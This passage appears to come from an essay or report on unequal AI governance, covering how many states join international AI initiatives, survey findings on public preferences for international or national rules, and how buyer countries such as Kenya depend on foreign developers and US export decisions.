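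Countries that buy AI also have less say in the rules. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 group of rich democracies had joined all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI governance, while a hundred other states had joined none. Görgen similarly complains that in September 2026 the companies asked for rules at the UN Security Council while planning their own standards body, and that governments of the Global South had no part in those plans.

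The UN count is good evidence of exclusion, but it does not separate countries that host leading firms from those that don't. Italy belongs to all seven initiatives without having a leading developer, while China has several leading developers but does not belong to all seven. Membership also gives a country limited influence over the firms, because most international rules on AI are not binding.

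Public opinion differs between the two groups of countries, but not always as expected. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. But Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms to government control. Lundgren and Tallberg connect this with earlier research in which people favoured private alternatives where states were less able to govern complex technology.

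More competition between developers would only partly help the countries that buy from them. Fifty American developers would probably offer Kenya lower prices than three would, but a single US export order could still cut Kenya off from all fifty.
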